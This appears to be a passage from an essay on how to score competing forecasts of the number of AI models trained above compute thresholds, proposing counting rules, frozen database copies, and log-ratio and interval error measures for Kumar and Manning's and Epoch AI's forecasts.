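How accurate each forecast looks also depends on which models it was meant to cover. Interpolating Kumar and Manning's medians gives 34 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, close to the 33 on the list. The rough path from Epoch AI's forecast gives 23, close to the 25 listed models that have compute figures.

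### A fair scoring rule

The RAND Forecasting Initiative set a useful precedent with its public forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will use the developer's own statement if there is one, otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, or experts and other research groups if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. This ranking prevents arguments about which source to believe, but not about precision. GPT-6 Astra is so close to 10^27 FLOP that revising its estimate up by about a tenth could decide the question.

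A rule for threshold counts needs a few more decisions, all made before anyone knows the result:

1. **What to count.** Count new training runs behind models released by the end of the year, and say whether models must be notable and whether they need a compute figure.
2. **Which copy of the database to use.** For the end of 2026, use a copy from early 2028, because Stanford HAI's revised counts suggest that most late entries arrive within about a year.
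3. **How to treat uncertain models.** Follow RAND's order of evidence, then count each model as its probability of being above the threshold. Publish the simple count as well.
4. **How to measure the error.** Score each year's new models, because a running total carries old errors forward.

Saving a fixed copy of the data is practical, since DataHub's March 2026 version of the files includes fields for confidence, upper and lower bounds on compute, and the date each entry was last changed. Scoring the same forecast against an early copy and a late one would also separate forecasting errors from revisions to the data.

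A sensible error measure for a median forecast is the absolute value of ln(forecast ÷ outcome), which is the same for a forecast of double the outcome as for one of half. Lower scores are better. If 12 new models in 2026 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 17 would score 0.35 and Epoch AI's forecast of 20 would score 0.51.

A score for interval forecasts should penalize width as well as misses. The usual score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Kumar and Manning publish intervals only for running totals. Their 90% interval for the end of 2026, 12–38, would score 26 if the total were 15 and 66 if it were 10. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 for the same date can't be scored this way because Epoch AI gives no probability for it.

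### What would settle it

A final count of fewer than 12 models above 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2026 would show that both forecasts were too high. The count probably can't show which forecast was better, because the medians of 24 and 30 differ by 25%, and random errors in the compute estimates can inflate a simple count by about that much.

The count at the end of 2027 will be a better test. A total near 47 models above 10^26 FLOP would favour Kumar and Manning, and one near 80 would favour Epoch AI. A total of about 61 would be equally far from both if errors are measured as ratios. Epoch AI could still be right if OpenAI uses its 400,000 chips for a single run and several competitors do the same. But reaching 80 would take at least 50 new models in 2027, and more if the 2026 total is below 30.

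Counting models by size could distinguish between the forecasts sooner than counting the total. For 2026, Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and Epoch AI expects about seven. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 more with between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's compute, while Epoch AI expects several times as many in that range as in the top group. Anyone could count both groups from a frozen copy of the database, but they would have to wait longer for late entries to the lower group.
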